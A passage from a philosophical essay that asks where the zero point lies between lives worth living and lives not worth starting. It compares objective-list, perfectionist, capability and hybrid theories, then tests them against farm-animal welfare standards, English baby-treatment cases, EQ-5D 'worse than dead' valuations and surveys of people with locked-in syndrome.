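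Neither the crib test nor Darwall's account shows where zero lies. A parent hopes for a very good life, and a child who gets half of what the parent hoped for may still have a life well worth living. The Pre-Existence Test adds a threshold because the caretaker has to say yes or no. She might permit a life that no parent would wish for, and Smuts says the threshold is fairly low.

### Three objections to the caretaker

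Smuts considers three problems for his test. One concerns lives of great self-sacrifice. If the caretaker lets such a person be born, she may seem to make the sacrifice compulsory, which would be unfair. Smuts replies that she foresees the person's choice but doesn't compel it. A harder example comes from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who imagined an ape that doctors repeatedly puncture with needles to produce a life-saving serum. The ape cannot understand why it suffers. Smuts thinks that lives like this may be meaningful without being worth living, and that the caretaker needs a theory of when they are. The narrower caretaker has an easier decision, because the patients' recovery is not good for the ape.

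Another problem is that some lives seem to be neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Smuts mentions people with modest welfare who spend their whole lives collecting rubber bands or copying out *War and Peace* by hand. The caretaker must allow or disallow these lives, although the reasons may favour neither choice. Smuts is willing to accept a middle category. But if one rubber-band collector is slightly happier than another, one life is better than the other, so they cannot both be exactly neutral. If we want a single zero point for the Total View, we should treat the middle category as a range in which we are unsure where zero lies.

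The last objection is circularity. If the caretaker knows everything, she knows whether the life is worth living, and the test becomes the claim that a life is worth living if someone who knows it is worth living would allow it. If she knows only the other facts, such as how many friends the person will have and how much pain, she needs a theory of what makes lives good to decide. Smuts concedes this and offers the test as an aid to finding such a theory, after which nobody will need the test. Metz reports Roberto Fumagalli's more sceptical view that every analysis of "a life worth living" is either too vague or reducible to other concepts.

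The case of the being in constant pain shows that the caretaker can do little without a theory. A caretaker who accepted the simple preference theory would let the being live if its wish to exist had a strength of 70, but not if it had a strength of 50. A hedonist caretaker who was equally benevolent and knew the same facts would refuse in both cases.

### Lists of goods and lists of bads

In *To Be or Never to Have Been*, Smuts outlines a theory on which lives worth living are high in objective goods and low in objective bads, and lives worth avoiding are the reverse. An objective list theorist can say the same about welfare alone.

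Philosophers have written more about the goods than about the bads. Hooker leaves moral goodness off his list because of what he calls the sympathy test. We feel sorry for people who have no friends or pleasures, unless they have enough other goods to compensate, but we don't feel sorry for people just for failing to live morally. He takes this as tentative evidence that we don't regard a moral life as a separate benefit to the person who lives it.

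As Shelly Kagan argues in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, we cannot identify what is bad for people just by reversing a list of goods. Pain is the obvious opposite of pleasure, but knowledge has several possible opposites. If ignorance is bad in itself, every life contains an unlimited amount of bad, because there are infinitely many truths that nobody will ever know. False belief is a better candidate, though a false belief formed carefully from misleading evidence hardly seems bad in itself. Bronski (2025) concludes in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives* that the only plausible opposite of knowledge is a false belief that goes against the believer's own evidence.

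Where zero falls depends on these choices. Imagine an engineered being that feels 10 units of pleasure a day and has no friends, knowledge, achievements or autonomy. If a missing good adds nothing, the being scores plus 10 a day and its life is worth living. If each of the four missing goods subtracts 3 units a day, it scores minus 2 and its life is not worth living. Two theorists could therefore agree on every item on the list of goods and still disagree about whether this being's life is worth living.

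We may feel sorry that the cheerful being has no friends, but on Hooker's test this shows only that we think friendship would make its life better. L. W. Sumner, whom Bronski discusses, gives the example of somebody drinking a fairly good wine who wishes it were better. The absence of a better wine doesn't make this one bad. Counting missing goods as zero seems right for the same reason, although their absence may cause loneliness or boredom, which are bad.

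The being in pain has no pleasure and no friends, and it is not autonomous, since Hooker thinks a person lacks autonomy if someone else controls her value judgments. Its pain therefore puts it at minus 40 a day, and its wish to exist adds nothing. But its maker could also fill its memory with physics and biology. If that knowledge is worth 50 units a day, the being scores plus 10 while hurting as much as before.

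Hooker's account of how goods add up offers some protection, because he holds that each good has diminishing value within a life. A first friendship or significant achievement benefits a person more than a tenth. Each further library of facts the maker installed would then raise the score by less than the one before. The maker could also give the being a friend and real work, and together these might outweigh the pain. That result is less troubling, because people in chronic pain can have lives worth living thanks to their friends and work.

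If pleasure has diminishing value but pain does not, that also bears on the life of torment and bliss. Suppose, for illustration, that a life's pleasure benefits its subject by 100 times the square root of its total amount, and each unit of pain subtracts 1. With 24 units of pleasure and 23 of pain a day, the life falls below zero after about 454 days. A pleasant life with 9 units of pleasure and 1 of pain a day stays above zero for about 246 years. A theorist can thus reject the first life without holding that some suffering is too bad for any pleasure to offset. The maker can still get a seventy-year life above zero, but only by making the hour of bliss about 1,350 times as intense as the pain, rather than 24 times.

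This method has a drawback too. If pleasure counts for less as it accumulates and pain does not, any life with a steady amount of both will eventually be bad, however mild the pain is. Humans may die before that happens, but an engineered being might live long enough to reach that point.

### Developing the capacities of one's kind

A list theorist has trouble explaining why these particular items are on the list. Perfectionists can explain it by their view that a good life develops and exercises the capacities characteristic of the subject's kind. The view goes back to Aristotle, who thought that humans live well by using reason well. Bronski describes three modern versions. Thomas Hurka counts theoretical reason, practical reason and the physical powers of the body as the relevant capacities. Antti Kauppinen thinks that people should exercise their capacities in balance over a lifetime.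 Gwen Bradford adds that capacities have aims, as theoretical reason aims at knowledge, and that people benefit most from achieving those aims, though trying is worth something too.

These views have trouble accounting for pain. Hurka accepts that pleasure has no value in itself on his theory, and Bronski argues that perfectionists have a similar difficulty explaining why pain is bad. The capacity to feel pain is part of human nature, yet nobody lives better by developing it. Bradford replies that pain is a failure of practical reason to achieve its aim. This correctly counts pain as bad for a being that wants relief and cannot get it, but it seems to give the wrong reason. A man who cannot get rid of an itch and a man who cannot get rid of agony fail in the same way, but the second is much worse off because of how the agony feels.

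A perfectionist can place zero at a life in which the being neither succeeds nor fails in exercising its capacities. If the being in pain does brilliant mathematics all day despite the pain, a theory that counts only the exercise of capacities will put its life well above zero. The cheerful being's score depends on its kind. Its life is a failure if it has a mind like ours and never uses it, but it may be a perfect specimen if it is the only member of a kind whose one capacity is for contentment. Its maker chooses the kind, so he can raise the score by designing a nature that is easy to perfect.

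### Capabilities and minimum thresholds

Sen and Nussbaum distrusted reports of satisfaction from people who had learned to expect little, so they proposed to look instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. In Sen's example, someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health, practical reason, play, relationships and the ability to avoid unnecessary pain. She sets a threshold for each and holds that plenty of one capability does not make up for a shortfall in another.

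This approach treats bads as shortfalls, which a theorist does not have to weigh against goods. The being in pain is below the threshold for avoiding pain, and its engineered wish to exist does not raise it above that threshold. The cheerful being is perfectly content but is below the thresholds for relationships and practical reason.

But Nussbaum's thresholds specify what a just society owes its members, and they would be absurd as a test of which lives are worth starting. Her list includes the ability to take part in political choices. If falling below any threshold made a life not worth living, nobody without a vote would have a life worth living, however happy her marriage or absorbing her work. Somebody could set lower thresholds for this purpose, but would need another theory of welfare to decide how low.

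### Goods that the subject must enjoy

Some philosophers combine objective goods with the subject's response to them. In *Well-being as enjoying the good*, Kagan (2009) explores the view that being well off requires taking pleasure in objective goods. Richard Kraut, a neo-Aristotelian whom Bronski discusses, holds that people flourish by exercising their powers and enjoying it. Joseph Raz, whom Hooker discusses, holds that well-being consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. On views like these, people don't benefit from joyless achievements or worthless pleasures.

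Metz's example of the orgasmatron, a pleasure machine from the film *Sleeper*, shows the appeal of the hybrid view. He asks whether you would create a child knowing that he would be wholeheartedly addicted to the machine all his life. Most people would hesitate, and a hybrid theorist can explain why, since the child takes pleasure in nothing good. Likewise, if the cheerful being enjoys nothing worthwhile and suffers nothing bad, a strict hybrid theory puts its life at exactly zero, however cheerful it feels.

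It is hard to believe that passive pleasure counts for nothing. Hooker imagines Ajay, who gains nothing in his pursuit of worthwhile goals but discovers a drink that he savours every night before bed. Ajay's life seems to have become slightly better. If so, passive pleasure counts for something, and a being with no other good in its life has welfare above zero. We may be reluctant to create the orgasmatron addict because we compare his life with the much better life a human child could have.

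Hybrid theories also have trouble explaining what makes a life worse. If pleasure counts in a life's favor only when the subject enjoys something objectively good, then by symmetry suffering should count against it only when the subject suffers from something objectively bad. But the being's pain might come from a faulty circuit and not be about anything. Such pain would not make the being's life worse unless the theorist counts pain as bad in itself, and a theorist who does so has less reason to deny that pleasure is good in itself.

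A hybrid theory can also end up counting the wish to exist. The philosopher John Finnis puts life itself on his list of seven basic goods. If existence is an objective good and the being enjoys existing, then on a hybrid theory it is enjoying a good, and that enjoyment could outweigh its pain, as being pleased to exist could on Feldman's view. Lee's argument that life has no value apart from what it contains therefore matters to list theorists and hybrid theorists, who can use it to keep existence off the list.

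Bronski denies that something benefits a person only if it is objectively good and she also has a positive attitude towards it. Someone who lifts more weight than ever before may gain from the achievement even if she finds it painful and never enjoys it. Bronski defends hybrid holism, the theory that objective goods and things that matter to the subject can each contribute to welfare separately, and that their value also depends on their place in the story of her life. For example, if a trainee teacher's many failures lead to his eventual success, they lower his welfare less than they would as isolated misfortunes. Bronski uses this to answer pessimists, who think that the bad in most lives outweighs the good.

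On this theory, the cheerful being can have a life worth living if its pleasures matter to it, though they don't make much of a story. Metz mentions a less generous view, on which a repetitive life would not be worth living even with plenty of pleasure. The being in pain has no success to redeem its suffering, but its maker might build it to regard each day of pain as an ordeal nobly survived. Bronski requires a person's story to fit the facts, which would rule out a delusion. But she accepts that facts often allow several readings, so a widow may see her husband's death as a tragedy or as something inevitable. Which reading a person adopts depends on their psychology, and the maker chooses the being's psychology. Narrative theories therefore need to limit how much a story can discount pain that still hurts.

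### Goods that leave their owner cold

The main objection to objective lists comes from Railton's view that nothing can be good for a person if it would not appeal to her at all. Bronski calls this the internal resonance constraint. Finnis, by contrast, thinks that taking part in basic goods is good for a person even if it is "emotionally dry, subjectively unsatisfying".

Many items on lists of objective goods already include an attitude on the subject's part. Nobody can enjoy a pleasure she is indifferent to, and two people who feel nothing for each other are not friends. Knowledge and some achievements are exceptions, because a person can have them without caring about them.

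Hooker answers more directly with the example of a woman who spends years resenting a relationship she did not choose. Late in life, she realises it was one of the most significant things in her life, perhaps the only significant one. She may think she was better off all along than she knew. Hooker argues that if this thought is true, it would have been true even if she had died without having it. Her resentment was a real loss to be weighed against the gain, but it did not automatically cancel the gain.

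The example is persuasive, but it does not refute Railton. He requires only that the person would find the thing attractive on reflection, and this woman does once she understands it. A better test would be an engineered being that knows all of physics and would remain indifferent to it however well it understood that knowledge. It is hard to see how the physics benefits this being. If it does not, the maker cannot raise the being's score by filling its memory with facts, because a good counts only if it could appeal to the subject. That condition concerns the being's attitude to physics, and it could care about physics without wishing to exist.

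The objection has much less force against the bads on the list. Everyone minds severe pain, so a list theorist can count it against the being's life without imposing a foreign standard. But if the cheerful being could not care about friendship under any conditions, deducting points for its lack of friends is as alienating as awarding points for physics that bores it. Railton's requirement therefore gives another reason to score missing goods at zero, not below.

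### The danger of outside judgment

People have used the idea of a life not worth living to justify mass murder. In 1920 the German jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a book arguing that the law should permit the destruction of "life unworthy of life". Under the Nazi programme now known as T4, doctors read forms to decide which patients in institutions should die, usually without examining them. By August 1941 the programme had killed about 70,000 people in gas chambers, and staff in many institutions went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war.

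The forms included a question about the patients' ability to work, and Hoche had described such people as a burden on the state. A welfare-based criterion excludes these considerations, because it concerns only how good a life is for the person living it. But this does not fully defend the criterion, because Hitler described the killings as mercy deaths in his written authorisation. The people in charge could present a judgment about cost as a judgment about welfare, and the patients had no chance to contradict them.

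A defender of an objective criterion can reply that a standard for creating lives does not give anyone permission to end them. The caretaker decides before the being exists, and her decision that the being in pain should not come into existence would not entitle anyone to kill it if it later existed.

This is a good reply to the fear of killing, but much of the abuse involved preventing births. A German law of 1933 led to the forced sterilisation of roughly 400,000 people, and the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. To cover these cases, the reply needs the further principle that a judgment about which lives are worth starting does not entitle officials to decide who may have children.

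Errors about welfare matter even if nobody coerces anyone, because prospective parents may act on them. Masny (2022), in *Wasted Potential*, cites Elizabeth Barnes's argument that people greatly overstate how much many physical disabilities reduce well-being, and disabled people's own reports often contradict outsiders' assumptions. An outsider whose theory counts every missing good as a bad may put a person's life below zero simply by listing what she can't do. Counting missing goods as zero would require the outsider to find enough actual suffering to outweigh everything good in the life. Smuts's fairly low bar is a sensible precaution against such errors.

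### Lists for beings unlike us

Lists of objective goods come from reflection on human lives, and humans may judge other beings by what a human would miss. In an example from Masny, you overhear a mother in a café say that her son Billy hardly leaves the house, rarely talks and takes no interest in anything, though he is becoming attached to his brother. His life sounds mediocre. Then you learn that Billy has a serious cognitive impairment, and that the bond with his brother is probably as good as it could be. Masny thinks Billy's life no longer seems quite so bad for him.

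To explain this, Masny proposes the Dual Theory, on which the goodness of a life for its subject depends both on well-being and on how far the subject realises their potential. Potential here means the highest well-being that this individual could reach without a major change to their constitution. The theory is a response to a trilemma about where to put the line for a life worth living:

- A single low line implies that a life like a domesticated mouse's, short and monotonous, would be worth living for a typical human.
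- A single high line implies that few if any animals have lives worth living.
- Separate lines for humans and animals treat two individuals with equal well-being differently because of their species.

On the Dual Theory, the same line applies to every subject, but unrealised potential counts against a life. Suppose the penalty is a quarter of the gap between a subject's well-being and their potential. A mouse with a well-being of 10 and a potential of 14 loses 1 and scores 9. A human with the same well-being and a potential of 90 loses 20 and scores minus 10, so the mouse's life is worth living and the human's is not.

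On this theory, if the cheerful being's maker gives it a mind capable of friendship and science and leaves that mind idle, its life may fall below zero. He could avoid that penalty by leaving those capacities out. Masny accepts something similar for humans, that it would be better for a person to be born without musical gifts she will never use, if her life would otherwise go the same way. Removing her gifts later, however, would not help her.

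On Masny's preferred account, a maker cannot make a life of pain worth living by building a being incapable of anything better. The account subtracts for unrealised potential, and subtraction cannot raise a negative score. Adding a bonus for realised potential could allow this, but Masny rejects the bonus because it could make a life worth living even if that life contained nothing good and a little pain.

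The trilemma is less pressing if we accept the low line and remember how little it implies. A human who lived like a contented mouse would miss almost everything that makes human lives excellent. That is a powerful reason to want more for her, but it does not follow that her life is bad for her. Masny acknowledges that some people find it too extreme to call a life with positive well-being not worth living, and offers a version of the view on which wasted potential makes a life worse but never pushes it below zero.

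The low line lets the same list apply to every kind of being without penalising those that cannot have some of the goods. Masny assumes such a common list in setting out the trilemma, following Eden Lin's view that one theory of welfare is true of every subject. The list may still be incomplete, because an engineered being might be capable of goods that no human has experienced and suffering that no human would recognise. If the caretaker's list omitted one of these goods, she might refuse a life worth living, though nobody would exist to lose by her mistake. She might also allow a life of torment because the list omitted a form of suffering, and the being would then have to live that life.

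## How is the line drawn for animals, infants and patients?

Vets, judges and health services have to decide whether lives are worth living, although philosophers have not agreed on a list of goods. They judge the lives of farm animals and newborn babies, who cannot form a wish to go on existing, and of patients, who usually can. Their working standards show how far a life can be judged without relying on that wish. But most of these standards concern whether a life should continue, and applying them to whether it was worth starting takes further argument.

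### Farm animals

The Farm Animal Welfare Council (FAWC), an independent adviser to the British government, proposed a scale with three levels: a life not worth living, a life worth living and a good life. FAWC (2009) held that every farm animal should have a life worth living from its own point of view, and that a growing number should have a good life. Ray and Schaffer (2015) quote the central requirement for a life worth living, that "the balance of an animal's experiences must be positive over its lifetime". Farmers must also keep any pain to the necessary minimum and provide for the animal's needs and some of its wants. A good life is well above this minimum, with more comfort, pleasure and interest. Wemelsfelder (2022) considers the idea of a good life scientifically under-developed.

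Farm animals cannot say how their lives are going, so inspectors look at how they live. According to ALAW's *The Farm Animal Welfare Council* (2023), the Council suggested four signs that a farming system gives animals lives not worth living: it causes severe negative mental states, frustrates normal behaviour, rules out positive experiences or leaves the animals physically debilitated. All four are evidence about the animals' experiences, not evidence of a wish to exist.

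The Council's example is a lamb that is castrated without an anaesthetic, lives at pasture and is then taken to slaughter. The Council thought such a lamb could have a life worth living, because the good months outweigh the pain of castration and the stress of transport. Suppose castration brings three days at minus 10, the journey and slaughter one day at minus 5, and the pasture 120 days at plus 1. The total is plus 85. It falls to plus 50 if pain counts twice as much as pleasure, and to minus 55 if it counts five times as much. The Council didn't specify how much pain should count relative to pleasure, so an inspector has to judge whether the good outweighs the bad.

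The Council considered more than the balance of an animal's experiences. ALAW reports that the Council opposed breeding animals to be less sentient, and gave the example of a pig engineered to feel no pain and not to respond to other pigs. The change might improve the balance for a pig that would otherwise have a miserable life. Someone who judges by the balance alone can answer that the pig would also lose the pleasures of company, but this would not explain an objection to removing only pain. The Council's objection seems to be partly about what breeders may do to animals, not only about how the animals' lives go.

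### Better off dead, or better never born?

The Council also wrote that an animal without a life worth living would "literally be better off dead", and that its keeper should quickly improve its life or kill it humanely. This confuses whether a life is worth starting with whether it is worth continuing. A hen rescued by a sanctuary after a miserable year in a cage is in the same position as the woman who escaped from captivity. The hen's life may not be worth living on the Council's lifetime balance, but killing her on the day of her rescue would make it worse.

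Yeates (2011), in *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?*, judges euthanasia only on the experiences the animal can expect from the time of the decision until it would otherwise die. If the unpleasant ones outweigh the pleasant ones, that is a reason to kill it. He applies the balance over a whole lifetime to breeding instead. This suits breeding because a breeder decides whether a whole life will start. European rules already forbade keeping animals for farming if their genes could be expected to harm their welfare, but he found it unclear how much harm was needed for the ban to apply.

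Yeates also divides the Council's lowest level in two. A life is worth avoiding if its unpleasant experiences outweigh its pleasant ones. The other lives at this level are neither worth living nor worth avoiding, either because the animal has no experiences or because its pleasant and unpleasant experiences exactly cancel out. Such a life is equivalent to being dead as far as the animal's experience goes. Yeates thinks this middle category will seldom matter in practice, because nobody could establish that an animal's experiences cancelled out exactly, but it gives the scale a non-arbitrary zero, the absence of experience.

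This is close to defining a neutral life as one without experiences, and vets already use a similar standard when they anaesthetise an animal for surgery. Opening the animal's chest while it was awake would cause pain and fear that no pleasure at the time could outweigh, so the vet prevents all experience for an hour. We can judge that unconsciousness is better for the animal than that hour awake without knowing whether it wants to exist.

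### What an animal's choices show

Scientists can find out some of what animals want by letting them choose. Suppose a hen will push through a door weighted with half a kilogram to reach litter she can scratch in, and through one weighted with a kilogram to reach food after some hours without it. Her choices are evidence that she wants both, and that at that moment she wants the food more. An experimenter could also place food on the far side of an unpleasantly hot floor and learn something about how much food makes up for how much discomfort. The hen's choices would then be roughly like the violinist's trades between playing and migraine.

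None of these choices is between existing and not existing. A hen choosing between litter and no litter will be alive either way. Running from a fox shows fear, and she would presumably run however bad her life was. An experiment could show that she prefers a large pen to a cage without showing whether life in either is above zero. The best evidence for that would come from adding up the good and bad parts of her days, using her choices as a guide to how much each part matters to her.

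Because animals cannot weigh their lives as a whole, people also disagree about what they lose by dying early. In a later report on education about farm animals, FAWC wrote that many people think it common sense that a healthy animal with a good life loses out if someone kills it, while others hold that it loses very little because it can hardly imagine the future. The second view makes the harm of death depend on something like the categorical desires that Williams described. The first view fits the Council's own measure more naturally, since an animal killed before it could have another good year has a smaller total. The Council avoided the dispute by placing no explicit moral value on a longer life. It could do so because its minimum standard requires only that the total be positive, which is possible whether a sheep dies at four months or at ten years.

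### Withdrawing treatment from a baby

A newborn baby has no more idea of its future than a lamb does, but most people agree that its death may be a great loss to it. English courts decide whether doctors may withhold life-saving treatment from a baby by asking what is in the baby's best interests. In *Re J* (1990), the Court of Appeal considered a boy born thirteen weeks early with severe brain damage. Doctors expected him to have little use of his limbs and probably to be blind and deaf, but to feel pain as other babies do. He was not dying, but the court held that doctors did not have to put him back on a ventilator if he stopped breathing.

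Lord Justice Taylor's test was whether the child, if capable of sound judgment, would find the life tolerable. The baby makes no such judgment, so the judge imagines one for him in order to set aside what the judge would think of losing his own sight and mobility. Lord Donaldson warned in the same case that very disabled people often find life rewarding when others would think it intolerable. The imagined preference is therefore a way of considering the evidence from the baby's side, but like the guardian angel's preference, it cannot determine where zero lies.

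The legal line is also below zero. The court began from a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life, so a baby whose future is slightly worse than nothing will usually get treatment. Suppose judges allow doctors to withhold treatment only if the remaining life is expected to be worth minus 20 or less. Withholding treatment is then evidence that the baby's future is below zero, but a baby who is treated may have a future worth plus 50 or minus 10. The margin is reasonable because a prognosis in the first weeks of life may be wrong, and a mistaken decision to let a baby die cannot be corrected.

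For a newborn, judging whether life is worth continuing is very close to judging whether it is worth starting, because nearly the whole life is still ahead. If a baby's remaining life would be bad for him, his life as a whole would be bad too, unless his first few days were extraordinarily good. The converse fails because of the margin. Even if parents knew before conception that a court would insist on treating their child, they still would not know that the child's life was worth starting.

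### Suing for having been born

"Wrongful life" cases, in which a child claims damages because negligence led to their birth, seem to raise directly the question of which lives are worth starting. In *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), a girl was born with severe disabilities after her mother caught rubella in pregnancy. She claimed that the doctors had failed to detect the infection and so had deprived her mother of the chance to have an abortion. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim, partly because damages are meant to put people in the position they would have been in without the negligence. Without it she would not have existed, and the judges did not see how a court could value non-existence.

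This is Broome's and Bykvist's objection to comparing a life with non-existence. As in Brown's case of Annabelle, it leaves open whether the girl's life was good or bad for her, so the ruling is not evidence about whether her life was worth starting. The legal claim is not evidence either, because a child can sue for money she needs for her care and still be glad that she exists.

In *Turpin v. Sortini*, also in 1982, the Supreme Court of California avoided the comparison by letting a deaf child claim the extra costs of her deafness but not damages for having been born. A judge can add up the cost of teachers and hearing aids without deciding where the zero level of welfare lies, so such an award is not evidence that the child's life falls below it.

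### States worse than dead

Health economists value states of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is a state equivalent to being dead. Their standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels of severity for each, from no problems to extreme ones, and so describes 3,125 states. Economists multiply a state's value by the number of years a patient spends in it to get quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to compare treatments.

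The values come from "time trade-off" interviews, in which people trade length of life for health. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. An interviewer asks somebody to imagine living ten years in a given state and then dying, and varies the length of a second, healthy life until the two lives seem about equally good. If the person would be as happy with five healthy years, the state's value is 5/10, or 0.5.

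When a state is so bad that the person would rather die at once than spend ten years in it, the interviewer adds ten healthy years to the beginning of both lives. The person then compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, worth 10 + 10*V*, with *t* healthy years, worth *t*. When the two seem equally good, *V* = (*t* − 10)/10, which is negative if *t* is less than 10.

The lowest value in the current British set is −0.567, for extreme problems on all five dimensions. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports that it comes from a statistical model based on interviews with 1,200 adults in 2023. Putting −0.567 into the formula gives a *t* of 4.33. Someone who agreed with the model would consider 4.33 healthy years as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the worst state, so they would give up 5.67 healthy years to avoid those last ten.

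No state can score below −1 in these interviews, because respondents have only ten healthy years to give up. Someone who would rather die today than live ten healthy years and then ten of torment answers *t* = 0, however terrible the torment. The method therefore helps little in deciding whether some suffering is too bad for any good to offset.

### Whose preferences set the scale?

The interviewees are members of the public, most of whom have never been in the health states they value. Devlin and colleagues explain that the health authorities prefer to ask the public because it pays for health care and may one day need it. A patient reports her own health in the questionnaire, and other people's preferences determine how much weight her answers get. This is a scale-setting use of preferences, since they fix both where zero lies and how pain, for example, trades off against mobility.

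A patient's own wish to live therefore has no effect on her score. Someone who reports extreme problems on all five dimensions scores −0.567 even if she badly wants to go on living. This protects the method against an engineered wish to exist, at least as long as nobody engineers the public's wishes too. If interviewers asked the being in constant pain to value its own state, its maker could control the answer by setting the strength of its wish to exist, *s*. Suppose that wish counts afresh each year, so that a year in pain is worth *s* − 60 to the being and a year without pain is worth *s* + 60. It would then value its state at (*s* − 60)/(*s* + 60), which is −0.09 at *s* = 50, 0.08 at *s* = 70 and 0.9 at *s* = 1,140.

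The public's preferences are a less solid foundation than the precision of the values suggests. In Devlin and colleagues' earlier set for England, the same worst state has a value of −0.285, about half as far below zero. In the British set from the 1990s, which had three levels of severity instead of five, the worst state was at −0.594 and about a third of all states were worse than dead, compared with 5.1 per cent in the set for England. The values also differ between countries. *Predicting EQ-5D-5L crosswalk from the PROMIS-29 profile* gives −0.530 for the worst state in France and −0.205 in Germany, using values carried over from the older questionnaire.

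Some of this variation may reflect real differences in what people want, but much of it seems to come from the method. In *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) list criticisms of the interviews for England, including that some participants did not understand the task and that answers bunched at convenient values such as 0.5, 0 and −1. In response, they planned the new British study with closer checks on its interviewers.

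The choice of value set can change whether a person's state counts as worse than dead, even if their health stays the same. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) applied both of the newer sets to the same answers from 7,169 adults living in private households. Under the set for England, 0.7 per cent of them were in states valued below zero, meaning worse than dead, compared with 1.2 per cent under the new British set. The body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service adopted the British set in August 2026.

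### Does health economics need death as its zero?

Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, argue that economists should stop using death to anchor the scale. They trace the practice to an arbitrary choice made around 1970. An early index treated death as the complete absence of function, so nothing could score lower. George Torrance and his colleagues then allowed negative values for states worse than death. To compare treatments, economists need only the size of each improvement. A gain from 2 to 6 quality-adjusted years is twice a gain from 2 to 4, and would still be twice as large if every total were 3 higher.

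On the Total View, whether to add a person depends on where the zero of the welfare scale lies. A scale that works well for choosing between hip replacements and heart drugs may still have its zero in the wrong place. This limits what we can learn from the practice of health economics about which lives are worth starting.

Sampson and colleagues consider replacing death with other anchors, including unconsciousness and sleep. These two suit the present question better than death because they separate the wish to go on existing from the quality of the experiences. The being in constant pain would refuse death at *s* = 70. But it would accept a dreamless sleep for the rest of the day, because the pain would stop and it would still exist. The maker could respond by also installing a wish to be conscious. But humans fear death much more than an afternoon's sleep, so asking them about sleep should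 show more clearly how the afternoon feels.

Even with a better anchor, time trade-off mainly concerns lives worth continuing. Interviewers ask adults about the next ten or twenty years, not the decades they have already lived. One can still add up these values over a whole life. Sixty healthy years followed by ten in the worst state come to 60 − 5.67, or about 54, so the life was worth starting although its last ten years were not worth continuing. The same ten years lived from birth would come to −5.67, but that sum relies on what healthy adults think of losing their health, and a child born in that state never had health to lose. The sum also leaves out anything the five questions do not cover, such as friendship.

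### Scales of satisfaction and moments to skip

Surveys of life satisfaction cover more than health. Respondents usually rate their lives from 0 to 10, but 0 is just the lowest available answer, not the neutral point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. As with quality-adjusted years, the neutral point affects the value of saving a life but not the value of improving one. Ten more years at 4 are worth 40 points if neutral is 0, 20 if it is 2, and minus 10 if it is 5.

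Researchers can ask people where the neutral point is, but the answer will depend on the question. Asking at what level they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied invites them to pick the middle of the scale. Asking at what level they would rather be dead should produce a lower answer, but it relies on their wish to go on living and has all the faults of the suicide test. Neither question is about a whole life. For lives worth starting, it would be better to ask at what constant level a life would be no better for the person than one without any experiences, though this is hard to imagine and people's answers might not be very useful.

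Another method is to ask people which parts of the day they would skip, with everything else left as it was. Metzinger's students, who chose the moments they would take into an afterlife, answered a similar question. The share of time people would skip is easy to misread, because a person might skip most of a day that is good overall. In the day described earlier, with eleven neutral hours, three pleasant ones and two unpleasant ones, she loses nothing by skipping the neutral hours. She might therefore skip thirteen of the sixteen hours, although the day is above zero if pleasure and pain count equally.

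Asking whether she would skip the whole day would reveal more, because she would have to weigh the three pleasant hours against the two unpleasant ones. As with the pill that would knock people out for an afternoon, the question has to make clear that skipping will not shorten her life or leave her work undone. Such answers, collected on enough days from childhood to old age, would bear on whether a life was worth starting. Her preferences would serve only as evidence of how her days went, or to set how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain, and she would never have to say whether she wanted to exist.

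### People with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only by moving their eyes. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and her colleagues published a survey of members of the French association for people with the condition. They wrote to 168 people, received 91 replies, and analysed 65 after excluding 26 with missing answers. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 72 per cent of the 65 described themselves as happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. Outsiders, by contrast, tend to assume that such a life must be dreadful. Only 21 per cent of the 65 spent most of the day on activities they considered important.

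The 72 per cent amounts to 47 people, or 28 per cent of those who received the survey. The unhappiest may have been the least likely to reply, and people with nobody to help them fill in the form could not reply at all. So the study shows that a fair number of people with locked-in syndrome are happy, but not that most are. This is enough to refute the view that the condition by itself makes a life not worth continuing.

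The same people's wishes about going on are harder to interpret. Seven per cent wanted euthanasia, but 58 per cent said that they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. If all 65 answered both questions, at least 30 per cent were happy and would still refuse resuscitation. These answers can be consistent, since a person may enjoy her life but fear the further brain damage that resuscitation could leave, or think that a sudden death would be a good way to die. But an observer who relied only on the wish to be resuscitated would have wrongly judged many happy people's lives not worth living.

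Later work makes it less likely that the happy answers reflected a passing mood. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reports on 39 patients surveyed in 2007 and again in 2013. Quality of life was stable or had improved for nearly three quarters of them, and how disabled they were in 2007 did not predict how they rated their lives in 2013. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviews the wider literature and reports that patients' quality of life is better than relatives and carers tend to assume. This is another reason to distrust outside judgment, including a zero set by healthy people who imagine being paralysed.

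The patients' ratings also lack a fixed zero. Bruno's team asked people to compare their present life with the best and worst periods they could remember, scored at plus 5 and minus 5. Zero on that scale is halfway between the two periods, which need not be a neutral life. Suppose a man's best years were worth 20 each and his worst were worth 10. If this year is worth 13, he will rate it minus 2, although his life is well above neutral. Someone whose past was mostly miserable could likewise give a bad year a positive rating.

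Self-ratings are more useful alongside direct questions about specific problems such as pain. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 49 per cent of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those in pain had not told the clinical staff. The most urgent reason to ask these patients is to find out where they hurt, since treating the pain could improve their lives whether or not those lives were already worth living.

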